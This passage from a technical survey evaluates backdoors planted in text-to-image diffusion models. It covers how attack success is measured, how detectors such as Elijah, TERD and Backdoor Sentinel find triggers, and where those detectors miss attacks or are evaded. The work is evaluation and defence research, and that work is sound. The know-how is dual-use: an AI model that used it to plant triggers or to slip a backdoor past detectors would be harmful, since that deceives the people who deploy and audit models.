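4. Calculate the probability of flagging so many images by chance. Below one in a million, the suspicious model passes as a copy, as long as the owner's own model also reconstructs the secret images much better than public models do.

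The test should flag about five of the 5,000 images by chance. Twenty flagged images would cross the one-in-a-million threshold, so a test that catches only 0.4% of members could succeed. Jiang and colleagues' test caught 75.3% of CIFAR-10 members at 0.1% FPR, and it worked almost as well after they had fine-tuned the model or added noise to its weights. But it found nothing in a new model trained only on the original model's output.

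Pooling magnifies errors as well as evidence. If the comparison images are slightly unsuitable and the true false positive rate is 0.4% instead of 0.1%, an innocent model will fail the test about half the time. Jiang and colleagues' one-in-a-million figure holds only if the 0.1% threshold is accurate, and setting that threshold depends on non-members from the same domain. Comparing the owner's model with public models gives little protection, because that comparison doesn't involve the suspicious model.

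An earlier method, CDI, uses pooling to show that a developer used the photographer's data. According to Jiang and colleagues, it combines several membership tests over a whole collection, applies a standard test for a difference between two averages, and identifies the collection with over 99% confidence. The test needs a second group of images that the developer did not use. The photographer could use her unpublished pictures, but she rejected most of them, so they may differ from her published work in a way that produces a false result.

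She could avoid this by choosing at random which pictures to publish and keeping the others private. The number of pictures she would need depends on the strength of the test. If PIA's AUC of 0.535 on LAION images came entirely from training, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, she would need about 700 published and 700 withheld pictures to have a 50% chance of getting a result significant at the 1% level.

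## Measuring whether a backdoor works

Researchers who study backdoors usually plant them in their own models, so they know what to look for, unlike someone testing for membership. They add the trigger, generate images and check for the backdoor target. How they can check depends on the kind of target. Lin and colleagues distinguish five kinds in BackdoorDM, their benchmark of nine published attacks.

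| Backdoor target | What the trigger should produce | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same picture every time | Pixel error against that picture |
| Patch | An ordinary picture with a set pattern in one corner | Pixel error in that corner, or a judge |
| Replaced object | A cat where the prompt asks for a dog | A judge |
| Added object | A dog and a zebra where the prompt asks for a dog | A judge |
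| Added style | The requested scene as a black-and-white photograph | A judge |

The judge is usually another neural network. For added objects, Lin and colleagues show sample pictures but give no success rates.

### Error against a fixed image

If the target is a fixed image, the evaluator can calculate the mean squared error (MSE) between each generated image and the target, which is the square of the pixel distance used in searches for copied images. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) added a trigger to 10,000 draws of starting noise and averaged the MSE of the resulting images. They also calculated the average structural similarity (SSIM) and gave the same triggers to the clean CIFAR-10 model they had started from. The table shows their results for one trigger, a grey box, with the SSIM in brackets.

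| Target | Clean model | 5% poisoning ratio | 10% poisoning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern | 0.106 (0.00) | 0.053 (0.42) | 0.003 (0.96) |
| Hat | 0.241 (0.00) | 0.158 (0.31) | 0.007 (0.97) |
| Shoe | 0.338 (0.00) | 0.102 (0.63) | 0.006 (0.98) |

An MSE of about 0.10 indicates no backdoor when the target is the corner pattern, but a partly working one when the target is the shoe. SSIM is easier to compare between targets, because the clean model scores almost exactly 0 on every target and a perfect match scores 1.

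An average can't show whether every image is slightly wrong or some are completely wrong. If each image at the 5% ratio were either a perfect shoe or as far from the shoe as the clean model's output, the average MSE would imply that 30% of the images failed, and the average SSIM would imply 37%. For the hat, the same calculation gives 66% and 69%. The rough agreement between the two metrics suggests that most images were either near-perfect copies of the target or complete failures.

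### From error to success rate

When the target is a fixed image, the evaluator calculates an ASR by choosing a cut-off and counting the images whose error is below it. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) uses an MSE cut-off of 0.05. *TooBad* (2026) also bases its ASR on distance from the target, and it reports the average MSE and SSIM.

The cut-off should be low enough that a clean model's images almost never score below it. With an average of 0.106 on the corner pattern, some of the clean model's images could still score below 0.05, and the average alone isn't enough to tell how many. The simplest safeguard is to report the clean model's ASR on the same triggered inputs alongside the backdoored model's.

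A cut-off can also make a small, consistent error count as total failure. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an attack called TrojDiff had an average MSE of 0.07 at every poisoning ratio from 10% to 90%. If every image had an error of 0.07, the ASR would be 0% with a cut-off of 0.05 and 100% with a cut-off of 0.1. Looking at a few of the images would show whether the backdoor works.

Rankings by MSE also depend on the poisoning ratio. At 10%, Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion attack had a lower error than its successor, VillanDiffusion (0.02 against 0.03). At 30%, VillanDiffusion had the lower error, but both errors were under 0.00003, so the difference would not be visible.

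### Judging objects and styles

When a backdoor replaces a dog with a cat, there is no reference image to compare the output with, so the evaluator needs a judge that can recognise cats. Lin and colleagues tried three kinds of judge.

The first was ViT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet categories. They listed all the ViT labels that matched the target, such as the breeds of cat, and counted a success when ViT's label for the triggered image was on the list.

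CLIP, the image-and-text network, turns an image and a text into lists of numbers that it has learned to make similar when the two match. The CLIP score compares these lists in the same way SSCD compares those of two images. Lin and colleagues averaged the similarity between each triggered image and the prompt with the target object written in. Calculating an ASR instead requires comparing each image's similarity with a cut-off or with its similarity to the original prompt. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) calibrates this comparison for the model it tests.

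A model that answers questions about pictures needs no list of labels and no cut-off. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) uses one called BLIP-VQA and asks it whether the target is in the image. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with this procedure:

1. Ask one yes-or-no question about the target, such as whether the image contains a cat. The ASR is the share of images for which the answer is yes.
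2. List the other objects and details in the prompt, leaving out the trigger and the object that the backdoor is meant to replace.
3. Ask a yes-or-no question about each item on the list.
4. Calculate the share of yes answers. Averaged over all images, this is the preservation rate, which measures how much of the rest of the prompt survives.

They measured accuracy on ordinary prompts in the same way, but counted every item in the list. For "three black dogs running on the beach", their example list is dog, three dogs, three black dogs and beach. A picture of three brown dogs on a beach would score 75%. An empty beach would score 25%, because it fails all three dog items. If the backdoor replaces dogs with cats, the preservation rate for this prompt depends only on the beach, so it can only be 0% or 100%.

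GPT-4o wrote the questions, answered them and calculated the scores in a single response, and its instructions named the backdoor target. A more cautious design would set the questions in advance and hide from GPT-4o which of them concerns the target.

### Replacing a dog with a cat

Lin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare five attacks meant to replace a dog with a cat. Two of them are versions of PaaS, one based on textual inversion and the other on DreamBooth, which are both methods of personalising a model.

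| Attack | ASR, ViT | ASR, GPT-4o | CLIP score | Preservation rate | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 23.9 | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| PaaS, textual inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 19.8 | 30.3% | 84.3% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 26.7 | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 21.7 | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 24.9 | 82.2% | 83.9% |

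RickRolling almost always produced a cat but kept almost nothing else from the prompt. Lin and colleagues gave this attack the target prompt "A photo of a cat", so it was meant to override the whole prompt, though they describe the result as a failure to maintain the rest of the content. Its preservation rate of 5.5% is roughly what any photo of a cat would score by chance, so it is a useful floor for that measure.

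The preservation rate has a more serious flaw, because it includes images in which the backdoor failed. If the trigger has no effect and the model draws the dog on the beach as requested, the image gets the full preservation score. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I's ASR fell from 40.3% to 8.3% and its preservation rate rose from 82.2% to 92.0%. Calculating preservation only for images that contain the target would avoid this, as would reporting the share of images that contain both the target and the rest of the prompt.

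The ranking of EvilEdit and the DreamBooth attack depends on which model is used to score them. DreamBooth scores higher with ViT (43.3% to 37.1%), but EvilEdit scores higher with GPT-4o (61.1% to 51.3%). EvilEdit also has the highest CLIP score of the five attacks, probably because CLIP measures how well the image matches the whole target prompt, including the parts unrelated to the cat.

ViT probably underrates EvilEdit because it gives each image only one label, so a picture of a cat on a sofa may be labelled "sofa". This affects attacks that keep the rest of the scene most. ViT and GPT-4o differed by 24 percentage points on EvilEdit, which preserved the most, and by 1.4 points on RickRolling, which preserved the least. ViT also found the requested object in only about half of the images generated without a trigger. But GPT-4o may answer yes too often, and Lin and colleagues don't compare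 its answers with human judgements.

Patches and styles were easier targets. GPT-4o detected BadT2I's patch in 99.6% of images, and the preservation rate was 89.7%. The benchmark's other patch attack, which only poisons the training data, did much worse. For black-and-white photographs, RickRolling had an ASR of 96.3% and BadT2I 91.3%, but BadT2I preserved far more of the prompt (90.7% against 65.9%).

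These results include no ASR for a clean model given the same prompts. The omission hardly matters at 96%, but it does at 8.3%. If the judge found a cat in a fraction $f$ of the clean model's images, a fairer estimate of the backdoor's own effect would be

$$\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{1-f}$$

With $f$ at 5%, BadT2I's 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 would shrink to 3.5%.

### Behaviour without the trigger

An attacker also wants the model to seem normal when the trigger is absent. FID is the usual test of this, but it can improve after an attack. Chou and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 14.8. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the backdoored models for all ten combinations of trigger and target had lower (better) FIDs, between 7.4 and 11.0.

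The improvement may come from the extra training rather than the backdoor. To test this, the backdoored model should be compared with a clean model given the same amount of extra training on clean images. Chou and colleagues trained such a clean model and report an FID of about 28.6, which they describe as better than the original's. But the original's FID was 14.8, and lower is better. Either the figure or the description is wrong, so the comparison can't show whether the backdoor caused the improvement.

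FID picks up severe damage, rising as high as 55 with the grey-box trigger and 90% poisoning. But with a stop sign as the trigger, it stayed below 8 even at that ratio, so a normal FID is no evidence that a model is clean.

LPIPS is more sensitive because it compares individual images. The evaluator gives the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and starting noise, then uses the internal features of an image network to measure the distance between the two pictures. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the textual-inversion attack had an LPIPS of 0.006, so its ordinary output had barely changed. RickRolling's was 0.175, although its accuracy on ordinary prompts was almost the same. The DreamBooth attack had the worst LPIPS (0.588), FID and accuracy.

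A high LPIPS shows that the pictures have changed, not that they are worse, and harmless fine-tuning would raise it too. Measuring LPIPS here also requires the original clean model, which someone who has downloaded a suspicious model may not have.

None of these measures shows whether the backdoor activates by accident. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a false trigger rate, the share of prompts with an incomplete trigger that still produce the target. Wording similar to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turned both a "beautiful cat" and a "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat) into a zebra. An ASR calculated only on the exact trigger would not count activations by similar wording.

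### How many images an ASR needs

An ASR is a proportion, so it has a sampling error. If $k$ of $n$ independent images succeed and $\hat p=k/n$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula gives zero when every image succeeds, which is plainly too optimistic. The Wilson interval, which *DiffSafeMerge* reports, avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

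With $z=1.96$, it gives these 95% intervals:

| Images | Observed ASR of 50% | Observed ASR of 95% | Observed ASR of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.4% to 59.6% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 96.3% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 93.5% to 96.2% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 94.6% to 95.4% | 99.96% to 100% |

Sampling error probably doesn't explain why the DreamBooth attack scores higher than EvilEdit with ViT but lower with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for one of their CLIP scores and report ASRs to a tenth of a percentage point, which suggests 1,000 images per attack. The standard error of the difference between the two attacks would then be about 2.2 points. DreamBooth's 6.2-point lead with ViT is 2.8 times that, and EvilEdit's 9.8-point lead with GPT-4o is 4.4 times. With 100 images per attack, the standard error would be about 7 points, and neither lead would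 be convincing.

The interval covers only the random variation between images generated from one model. Training the backdoor again with a different random seed may give a different ASR. Suppose three seeds give 90%, 95% and 70%, with 1,000 images each. Pooling all 3,000 images gives 85%, with a margin of only 1.3 points either way, but the spread between seeds implies a standard error of 7.6 points. *DiffSafeMerge* pools its images this way but also reports the standard deviation across three seeds, which would reveal such a spread.

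Images from the same prompt are not fully independent either. A thousand images from ten prompts say little about an eleventh prompt.

### Short prompts, long prompts

Chew and colleagues tested four attacks on short prompts ("a photo of" followed by the trigger) and on 100 longer COCO captions. The table shows one trigger per attack, and each cell gives the ASR measured with CLIP, followed by the ASR measured with GPT-4o.

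| Attack | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 97%, 100% | 100%, 97% |
| RickRolling | 100%, 94% | 50%, 52% |
| Textual inversion | 100%, 100% | 30%, 42% |
| EvilEdit | 100%, 100% | 2%, 5% |

Chew and colleagues attribute the drops to attention. If a prompt has $M$ tokens and the network attends to them equally, the trigger gets $1/M$ of the attention, so its share shrinks as the prompt grows.

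Their prompts suggest another explanation. In their published examples, the trigger comes at the end of an unrelated caption, such as "beautiful cat" after a description of a person lying on a bed. EvilEdit changes what the model draws for that phrase. If the model draws only the person, the backdoor has nothing to change. Giving the same prompts to a clean model would show how often it draws a cat.

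This may be why Lin and colleagues measured 61.1% for EvilEdit, also with COCO captions. In their test, the object to be replaced was apparently part of the scene described. *Tuning Just Enough* measures ASR with simple prompts such as "a dog on the sofa" because COCO captions are often too generic or noisy for judging a specific object. Simple prompts cleanly test whether the backdoor exists, but they probably overstate how often it would work on the prompts people write.

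### Samplers and model versions

A backdoor can seem to disappear when the evaluator changes the sampler. With 10% poisoning and a stop sign as both trigger and target, Chou and colleagues' attack had an MSE of 0.009 with the original sampler. With the same weights and DDIM, the MSE was 0.128, close to the clean model's 0.148, so the backdoor had almost stopped working. They attribute this to DDIM dropping the original sampler's assumption that each step depends only on the one before.

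Lin and colleagues found a similar effect. The error rose from 0.02 to 0.36 for Chou and colleagues' attack with DDIM, and from 0.03 to 0.14 for VillanDiffusion with each of three other samplers. It stayed at 0.07 for TrojDiff. An evaluator who tests only one sampler may therefore declare a backdoored model harmless.

Most attacks also did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on 1.5. The DreamBooth attack's ASR fell from 51.3% to 4.4%, while EvilEdit's fell only from 61.1% to 52.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the newer version is more robust because its training data were more diverse. The attacks' settings may also suit the older version better. The textual-inversion attack and BadT2I's patch attack have identical ASRs and preservation rates on version 2.0, probably because of a copying error, so one of those rows is unreliable.

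The same attack on the same kind of model can give very different results. Chou and colleagues attacked a model of celebrity faces, with glasses as the trigger, a cat as the target and a 50% poisoning ratio, and reported an MSE of 0.00002 and an FID of 7.5. Lin and colleagues also attacked a model of celebrity faces, using the same trigger, target and poisoning ratio but half as many passes through the data. They reported an MSE of 0.26 and an FID of 57.4, and suggest that longer training might help. A poor score in a benchmark may therefore reflect how the benchmark's developers trained the backdoor rather than what the attack can do.

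### Checking the judges against people

Chew and colleagues compared their automated judges with people. Three annotators looked at 200 images and decided by majority whether each contained the backdoor target. CLIP's label matched the majority decision on 99.0% of the images, and GPT-4o's on 98.5%.

The test was easier than those figures suggest. Chew and colleagues generated the images using their defence, which rewrites prompts to disrupt triggers, so few images contained the target. Averaged over the nine triggers they tested, the ASR with this defence was 12% measured with CLIP and 10% measured with GPT-4o. If the sample was typical, labelling every image as not containing the target would have matched the annotators' labels almost 90% of the time. GPT-4o's labels differed from the annotators' on three images. If all three contained the target, GPT-4o missed about one in seven of the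 images that did.

Over 90% of the successes under this defence also came from VillanDiffusion, which changes the whole picture and is therefore easy to spot. The check provides little evidence about harder cases, such as a small object in a busy scene.

The two judges sometimes give very different results. When Chew and colleagues used another defence, T2IShield, on short prompts with one of the textual-inversion triggers, the ASR was 93% with CLIP as the judge and 38% with GPT-4o. T2IShield tends to destroy the prompt's original meaning, so many of the images may have been distorted or ambiguous, and the human check did not cover them.

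*Awakening the Hydra* reports a human ASR alongside the CLIP one, based on 100 random images per model. Only one annotator judged each image, so there is no way to tell how often people would disagree. The attacks involve up to 500 pairs of original and target concepts, so in the largest tests at least 400 pairs had no image in the human sample. A more informative check would use similar numbers of successes and failures from every type of target, and report misses and false alarms separately.

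A judge whose scores match human judgments today may also change. OpenAI can update or withdraw GPT-4o, whereas anyone can keep a copy of CLIP or BLIP-VQA because their weights are public. CLIP also comes in different versions, and Lin and colleagues used a larger one than Chew and colleagues did. If researchers publish their generated images along with the scores, others can score the old images with a new judge and check whether a difference between two papers comes from the backdoors or from the judges.

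## Detecting a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a diffusion model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what the trigger or target is, so they can't calculate an ASR. They can instead use a model-level detector to look for a backdoor in the weights, ideally before anyone uses the model, or an input-level detector to check whether a particular prompt or starting noise contains a trigger. A backdoored model may receive only ordinary inputs for months, so a lack of input-level alarms doesn't show that the model is clean.

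For a classifier, an auditor can search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign a given label to every input, and repeat this for each label. If one label's pattern is unusually small compared with the others, that suggests a planted trigger. Diffusion models have no labels to try, so detectors for them look for side effects of a backdoor, such as generated images that are too alike or abnormal noise predictions.

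### Reconstructing the trigger

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built a model-level detector for attacks that put the trigger in the starting noise. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel, while triggered noise averages to the trigger pattern. A backdoored network has to react to that shift from the first step, so An and colleagues search for a pattern $\tau$ that shifts the network's average prediction in proportion to itself:

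$$L(\tau)=\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\varepsilon_\theta(\varepsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\right\rVert$$

Here $T$ is the noisiest step and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the value that gave the best detection on a subset of their models. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random pattern and adjust it to reduce $L$.
2. Add the pattern to 16 draws of starting noise and generate 16 images.
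3. Calculate the uniformity score, which is the average distance between pairs of these images, and a second score for how noisy the images are.
4. Flag the model if its score is below a threshold.

A working trigger should turn all 16 draws into nearly the same clean picture, which makes both scores low. In a model without a backdoor, the pattern usually just spoils the images.

An and colleagues set the threshold by running the same steps on clean models and choosing the value that 5% of them fell below. They used 80% of their 151 clean models for this, so the threshold depended on about six models. They tested the method on the remaining clean models and 296 backdoored ones. Accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% across the groups of models with the uniformity score, and from 96% to 100% with the noisiness score. A second version, a classifier trained on clean models and on models backdoored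 by a different attack, was at least 98% accurate in every group.

Those accuracies combine misses and false alarms. The 5% false-alarm rate was An and colleagues' target, and they don't report the actual rate on the clean models they set aside. They set aside only about 30, so even if there had been no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

Elijah uses clean models for the same purpose as membership inference uses non-members, and it has the same difficulty finding comparable ones. Its threshold is valid only if the suspicious model resembles the clean models in everything except the backdoor. An auditor can download or train enough clean models to check a small CIFAR-10 model, but there may be none to compare with a large model of a new design.

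### Searching for a loss of variety

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches directly for a pattern that makes the generated images alike. It converts the images into features with a pre-trained network and adjusts the pattern to raise the average similarity between those features.

Some shifts in the starting noise make even a clean model produce only black squares or static. Jiang and colleagues call these shifts natural triggers, and exclude them by penalising images whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is below 0.1 or above 8.5. Without this penalty, accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack.

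Jiang and colleagues score a model by its max similarity cluster ratio, roughly the share of generated images that belong to one group of close matches. Two images match if the similarity of their features is above 0.9, and a ratio of at least 0.5 counts as a backdoor. Both cut-offs are fixed, so the auditor needs no clean models, but Jiang and colleagues chose them from experience with the kinds of model they tested. A clean model that generates brain scans might well exceed 0.5, because a general-purpose network would produce similar features for every scan.

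Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, and ran the classifier version of Elijah for comparison. The table shows accuracy, with the ASR of the reconstructed trigger in brackets where they measured it.

| Attack and type of model | Elijah, original test | Elijah, re-test | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% (56%) | 100% (90%) |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
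| TrojDiff, fixed image | 98% | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 100% | 62% (9%) | 97% (83%) |
| VillanDiffusion, CelebA-HQ, fast samplers | – | 100% (0%) | 100% (95%) |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model | 100% | 50% (0%) | 100% (100%) |

Elijah's accuracy on two groups of VillanDiffusion models fell from 100% to 62% and 50% when the developers of a rival method tested it against the same attack. Differences in how the two teams trained their models may explain part of the fall.

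In the fifth row, Elijah distinguished the clean models from the backdoored ones every time, even though the triggers it reconstructed never produced the target. It must have relied on some other difference between the two groups, perhaps in how they were trained, and there is no reason to expect that difference in a backdoored model from another source.

Diff-Cleanse also detected TrojDiff backdoors whose target is a whole class of images, such as horses, with 100% accuracy. The uniformity score is poorly suited to these backdoors because pictures of different horses can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

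### Testing the starting noise

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, criticise Elijah's fixed value of $\lambda$. In their analysis, a backdoored network's prediction for triggered noise is off by some multiple $d(t)$ of the trigger $r$. Near the noisiest step, $d$ is about 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, so 0.5 is a compromise that suits neither. An auditor doesn't know $d$, but can cancel it. The error is the same for any two draws of noise, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

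$$\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{(1)},t)-\varepsilon_1\big]-\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{(2)},t)-\varepsilon_2\big]\approx -d(t)\,r+d(t)\,r=0$$

TERD searches for the trigger that brings this difference closest to zero, with an extra term that stops the trigger from shrinking to nothing. The noisy inputs $x_t$ should contain the target image, which the auditor doesn't have. Almost none of that image is visible near the noisiest step, so Mo and colleagues first substitute random noise for it, then refine the trigger using images generated in a few steps.

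TERD uses the reconstructed trigger $r$ to detect both backdoored models and triggered inputs. It checks a model by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between triggered and ordinary starting noise. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is $\lVert r\rVert^2/2$, so a reconstructed trigger with a large norm suggests a backdoor. For inputs, TERD checks whether a given starting noise looks more like ordinary or triggered noise.

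Mo and colleagues report that TERD detected every positive case with no false alarms. Lin and colleagues got the same result when they tested TERD's input-level detection on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Perfect scores are less surprising here than elsewhere. Suppose a trigger adds 0.5 to 600 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 noise input. Ordinary and triggered noise are then $0.5\sqrt{600}\approx 12$ standard deviations apart along the direction of the trigger. If the trigger has been reconstructed accurately, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one in a billion inputs. The test needs no clean inputs for calibration, because ordinary starting noise is Gaussian by design and the auditor therefore knows its distribution exactly.

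The input test is useful only where outsiders can supply the starting noise, because a company that always draws its own noise has practically no chance of drawing a trigger by accident. The test also can't detect a trigger in a prompt.

### Varying the prompt, comparing attention maps

UFID, a detector by Guan and colleagues, makes random changes to an input, generates an image from each version and measures how similar the images are. Ordinary inputs should give varied images, while a trigger that survives the changes should keep producing its target. UFID uses only the finished images, so an auditor can run it without access to the weights, but it typically needs four full generations per prompt.

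For each token in the prompt, T2IShield averages the cross-attention weights over all the generation steps to map where in the picture that token has its effect. In an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" covers the dog and the map for "sofa" covers the sofa. With some triggers, the maps for all the words become nearly the same, which T2IShield's developers call the assimilation phenomenon. T2IShield scores the maps and flags the prompt if they are too similar. Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield on 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, using a cut-off of 2.5 for one version of the score.

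Lin and colleagues also compared these maps across backdoors. The maps converged when a VillanDiffusion trigger produced a fixed image, but stayed distinct when EvilEdit replaced a dog with a cat. This makes sense because a fixed image overrides the whole prompt, while after a single object is replaced, the other words still affect the image as usual. Lin and colleagues point out that with EvilEdit the map for "dog" covers a cat, and suggest that a finer-grained detector could look for such mismatches.

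### Jumps between noise predictions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, noticed that triggers make the network's predictions change abruptly between neighbouring steps. For a prompt $c$, they measure the mean squared difference:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\varepsilon_t(c),\,\hat\varepsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

The network makes these predictions during any generation, so an auditor needs only a log of them, though the company running the model has to agree to share it. To set the thresholds, the auditor records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the score at each step for 500 clean prompts on the same model. The threshold is

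$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

where $k_t$ varies from 2.5 at the steps with the most natural variation to 6 at the steadiest. The detector checks roughly the first 60% of the generation and flags the prompt if the score exceeds its threshold at any step.

This calibration needs clean prompts rather than clean models, and clean prompts are much easier to find. But the company supplies the prompts, and the auditor has to trust that none contains the trigger. Changing the strength of classifier-free guidance also changes the scores, so each guidance setting needs its own baseline.

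Wang and colleagues compared their detector with UFID, T2IShield and NaviT2I. NaviT2I hides parts of the prompt in turn and measures how the network's internal activations change at the first step. For each attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Each cell shows the accuracy and the AUC. T2IShield has two versions, and its figures are for the one with the better average.

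| Backdoor | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | 91.9%, 0.980 | 72.4%, 0.859 | 93.9%, 1.000 | 96.2%, 1.000 |
| Patch, one-character trigger (BadT2I) | 50.9%, 0.452 | 50.9%, 0.514 | 91.4%, 0.954 | 93.8%, 0.967 |
| Patch, sentence trigger (BadT2I) | 58.9%, 0.603 | 51.1%, 0.578 | 74.5%, 0.858 | 91.2%, 0.958 |
| Replaced object (DreamBooth) | 66.7%, 0.714 | 59.1%, 0.687 | 52.7%, 0.658 | 74.9%, 0.813 |
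| Replaced object (EvilEdit) | 54.2%, 0.495 | 49.1%, 0.501 | 63.4%, 0.748 | 74.4%, 0.804 |

UFID and T2IShield detect backdoors that produce a fixed image, but they do little better than chance on most other kinds. A backdoor that adds a patch in one corner leaves the rest of the picture free to vary, so the images from a triggered prompt are about as diverse as usual. The results for EvilEdit are consistent with the attention maps that Lin and colleagues saw.

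Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, but their reported accuracies limit what those rates can be. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to twice the error rate. For Backdoor Sentinel on EvilEdit, the sum is 51%, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean missing 46% of the triggered prompts. On the fixed image, the sum is 7.6% even though the AUC rounds to 1. An AUC that high means the score separated clean from triggered prompts almost perfectly, so most of the errors must come from where the thresholds were set.

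The EvilEdit result may also be too favourable. Its trigger was "beautiful dog", and Wang and colleagues chose clean test prompts that didn't mention dogs, so a detector that merely reacted to dogs would have done well. Clean prompts about ordinary dogs would have been a better comparison, as would running the triggered prompts through a model without the backdoor.

### BackdoorDM's results for removing backdoors

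Elijah and T2IShield are also designed to remove the backdoors they detect, and Lin and colleagues tested how well this works. Elijah uses its reconstructed trigger to retrain the model, so a poor reconstruction should leave the backdoor working. The table shows the error against the target image, and a higher error after the repair means a weaker backdoor.

| Attack | MSE before | MSE after Elijah |
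|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Elijah broke the BadDiffusion backdoor but had no effect on InviBackdoor, an attack that An and colleagues had not tested. It had only a small effect on TrojDiff, and the FID got worse by almost 12, whereas An and colleagues had reported removing TrojDiff backdoors completely. It is hard to tell how much of the VillanDiffusion backdoor survived, because Lin and colleagues don't give a clean model's error for this target.

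On object replacement, T2IShield cut the ASR of all five attacks to zero, but accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell from between 71% and 84% to exactly zero. A model that can't draw anything recognisable is useless, even if its backdoor no longer works. Such a total collapse in all five cases may be due to a fault in the benchmark's software rather than in T2IShield.

Lin and colleagues also tried replacing words in every prompt with synonyms, which requires no detection. This lowered the textual-inversion attack's success rate from 88.7% to 40.0%, but BadT2I's rose from 40.3% to 83.3%, an increase they don't explain.

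### Miss rates for unfamiliar attacks

The 296 backdoored models used to test Elijah came from only three attacks. Two of these, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, were invented by researchers who also worked on Elijah. An and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio from 5% to 90% and the trigger's width from 3 to 9 pixels, and Elijah detected the backdoor every time, which shows that it works on variations of attacks it was designed for.

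If a detector caught all 296 models, and they were a random sample of the backdoors in circulation, the auditor could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below about 1%. But models made with the same attack tend to be caught or missed together, so counting attacks is more realistic. With three attacks and no misses, the detector could still miss up to 63% of all attacks at the same confidence level. Even that bound assumes the three were picked at random from everything attackers might use, but researchers used published attacks.

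The prompt detectors have the same problem. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 prompts per attack, which keeps the sampling error small, but all the triggered prompts for an attack share essentially one trigger and one target. Their main table therefore covers only five triggers.

Each detector relies on a side effect that its developers saw in known attacks, and will miss a backdoor that lacks it. Some attackers also design their backdoors to escape detectors. It would be fairer to develop a detector on some attacks and test it on others. An and colleagues partly did this by training their classifier on one attack and testing it on another, but they had already chosen the two scores and the value of $\lambda$ after looking at all three attacks.

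Detection accuracy can fall when the model changes, even if the attack stays the same. NaviT2I's accuracy on BadT2I's one-character trigger was 91.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 51% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has a different architecture. Wang and colleagues had to change their score for the newer model, where its accuracy was 76.7%. On SDXL, which is larger than Stable Diffusion 1.4, their accuracy on EvilEdit was 66.4%.

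False alarms are easier to deal with than missed backdoors, at least for trigger reconstruction. If backdoored models are as rare as memorised prompts probably are, most alarms will be false, but the auditor can check them by looking at the images the reconstructed trigger produces. If different starting noises all produce the same image, such as a cartoon cat, that is good evidence of a stored image, whatever the threshold was. When the search finds nothing, the auditor has no image to check and can't tell a clean model from one whose trigger the search missed.

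## Telling backdoors and memorisation apart

Suppose a text-to-image model returns the same photograph whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The photograph may have appeared hundreds of times in the training data with that phrase in its caption, or an attacker may have planted the link. In both cases the model has stored the photograph and linked it to the phrase, so the output alone can't show which happened.

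Researchers use the word "trigger" for both backdoors and memorisation. *MemBench* (2024) calls prompts that bring back memorised images "trigger prompts", and Wen and colleagues call the words responsible "trigger tokens". An odd-looking cue also doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025), a study of generated chest X-rays, links memorisation to traces that de-identification left in the prompts and that nobody meant as a trigger.

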